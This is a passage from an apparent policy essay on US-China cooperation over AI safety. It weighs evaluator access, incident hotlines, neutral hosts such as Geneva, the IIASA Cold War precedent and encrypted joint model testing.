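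An evaluator who works inside a company can see failed tests and unreleased models, which visitors with a few days' access might miss. A company that trusts the evaluator can allow this without publishing anything. But a government that treats AI as a military asset may want to decide who gets such a job, and it is hard to imagine Washington accepting a Chinese citizen as an evaluator at OpenAI. The scheme could make American developers more honest with American evaluators without giving Beijing any information.

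Agreeing on pace is harder than letting evaluators in, because a developer that slows down falls behind one that doesn't. Amodei and Altman could watch each other fairly well, since they hire from the same pool of people and their models compete in public. Neither can see what a laboratory in Hangzhou is training. Bessent said in November that American developers needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A developer that accepted his view could let evaluators in, but would be very unlikely to agree to slow down.

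### Whether a neutral host helps

Joint testing and military limits fit rather well with the pessimistic view that a division into blocs will end safety cooperation because all the useful kinds reveal secrets. Shared science and the incident channel don't fit it well. The United States refused to back a scientific report that China supported, even though the report asked for no secrets. The two rivals also agreed to set up an incident channel while one was tightening chip controls and the other was protesting them.

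Advocates of neutral hubs think the right host can make cooperation possible. Some evidence comes from Geneva, where American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in May 2024. In July 2026 the city hosted the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together with companies and researchers. Advocates can also cite Singapore's research consensus.

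But the United States and China negotiated the channel and the military understanding in New York, Washington and Shenzhen, so they evidently did not need a neutral city. A neutral host matters more when people have no official reason to meet, as with scientists from rival countries, or when small countries want to take part. The Tribune's commentator complains that the great powers have built "a private room for themselves", and a channel between two governments does not help a hospital in Nairobi.

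The Cold War offers a good test of the case for neutral hosts, because Austria housed a research institute with members from both superpowers. President Lyndon Johnson proposed the institute in 1966, and scientific organisations from 12 countries founded it in 1972 as the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA). Austria housed it in a former Habsburg palace at Laxenburg, near Vienna. Its members were academies and similar bodies, not governments, so American and Soviet scientists could work together without a treaty between their countries. They studied energy, water, population and pollution, and avoided weapons research.

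IIASA's best-known success concerned acid rain. In the 1980s its researchers built RAINS, a computer model that estimated how much of each European country's sulphur pollution fell on its neighbours and what it would cost to reduce. Governments could use the model to see which forests and lakes would benefit from different cuts. Negotiators used it to share out the reductions in a 1994 sulphur agreement. The Cold War had ended by then, but scientists had built the model during it, and both sides knew where the numbers came from.

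IIASA's history also supports the pessimists. In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was using the institute to spy and acquire technology, and the Reagan administration stopped paying for American membership. The US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's Royal Society withdrew in 1982. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences then took over the American seat with private money. The institute survived because its members were not governments, but its location in neutral Austria did not stop the US government from withdrawing support when relations with the Soviet Union worsened.

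The comparison is encouraging for projects like the Singapore Consensus. If the American government leaves a scientific panel, American researchers can still take part through a university or a charity, as they did at Laxenburg. The precedent is much less useful for testing. A Soviet official could learn how much sulphur reached Norway without learning anything about American missiles, but testing a frontier model may reveal how well it hacks.

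A neutral laboratory might reduce that problem. A developer could put an encrypted model on locked computers in Geneva, a foreign government could add encrypted test questions, and both sides would see only an agreed score. The host would need advanced chips, which the US government could refuse to supply, and both sides would have to trust the computers. Chinese officials who remember Crypto AG's rigged cipher machines might want to inspect every part. The score would also reveal how capable the model was, unless the laboratory reported only whether it had passed.

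A real incident would be the best test of the warning line. If an American agent caused damage in China and Washington reported it before Beijing found out, the pessimistic reading would look much weaker. If officials instead learned about it from the press and the line went unused, the September agreement would look like little more than a summit announcement. Before any incident, the two governments could publish a threshold for warnings, name the people who would answer the line and run an exercise.

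Joint testing would require American and Chinese evaluators to run the same questions on an unreleased model from each country and accept the results. If they could not agree on a laboratory in either country and met in Geneva or Singapore instead, the host could fairly claim some credit. Shared limits would require each government to let the other check a system it would rather hide. Britain could test cooperation on a smaller scale much sooner by asking Washington to promise in writing that the British institute will keep its access during the next export order. If a close ally cannot get that promise, China is unlikely to get anything better.
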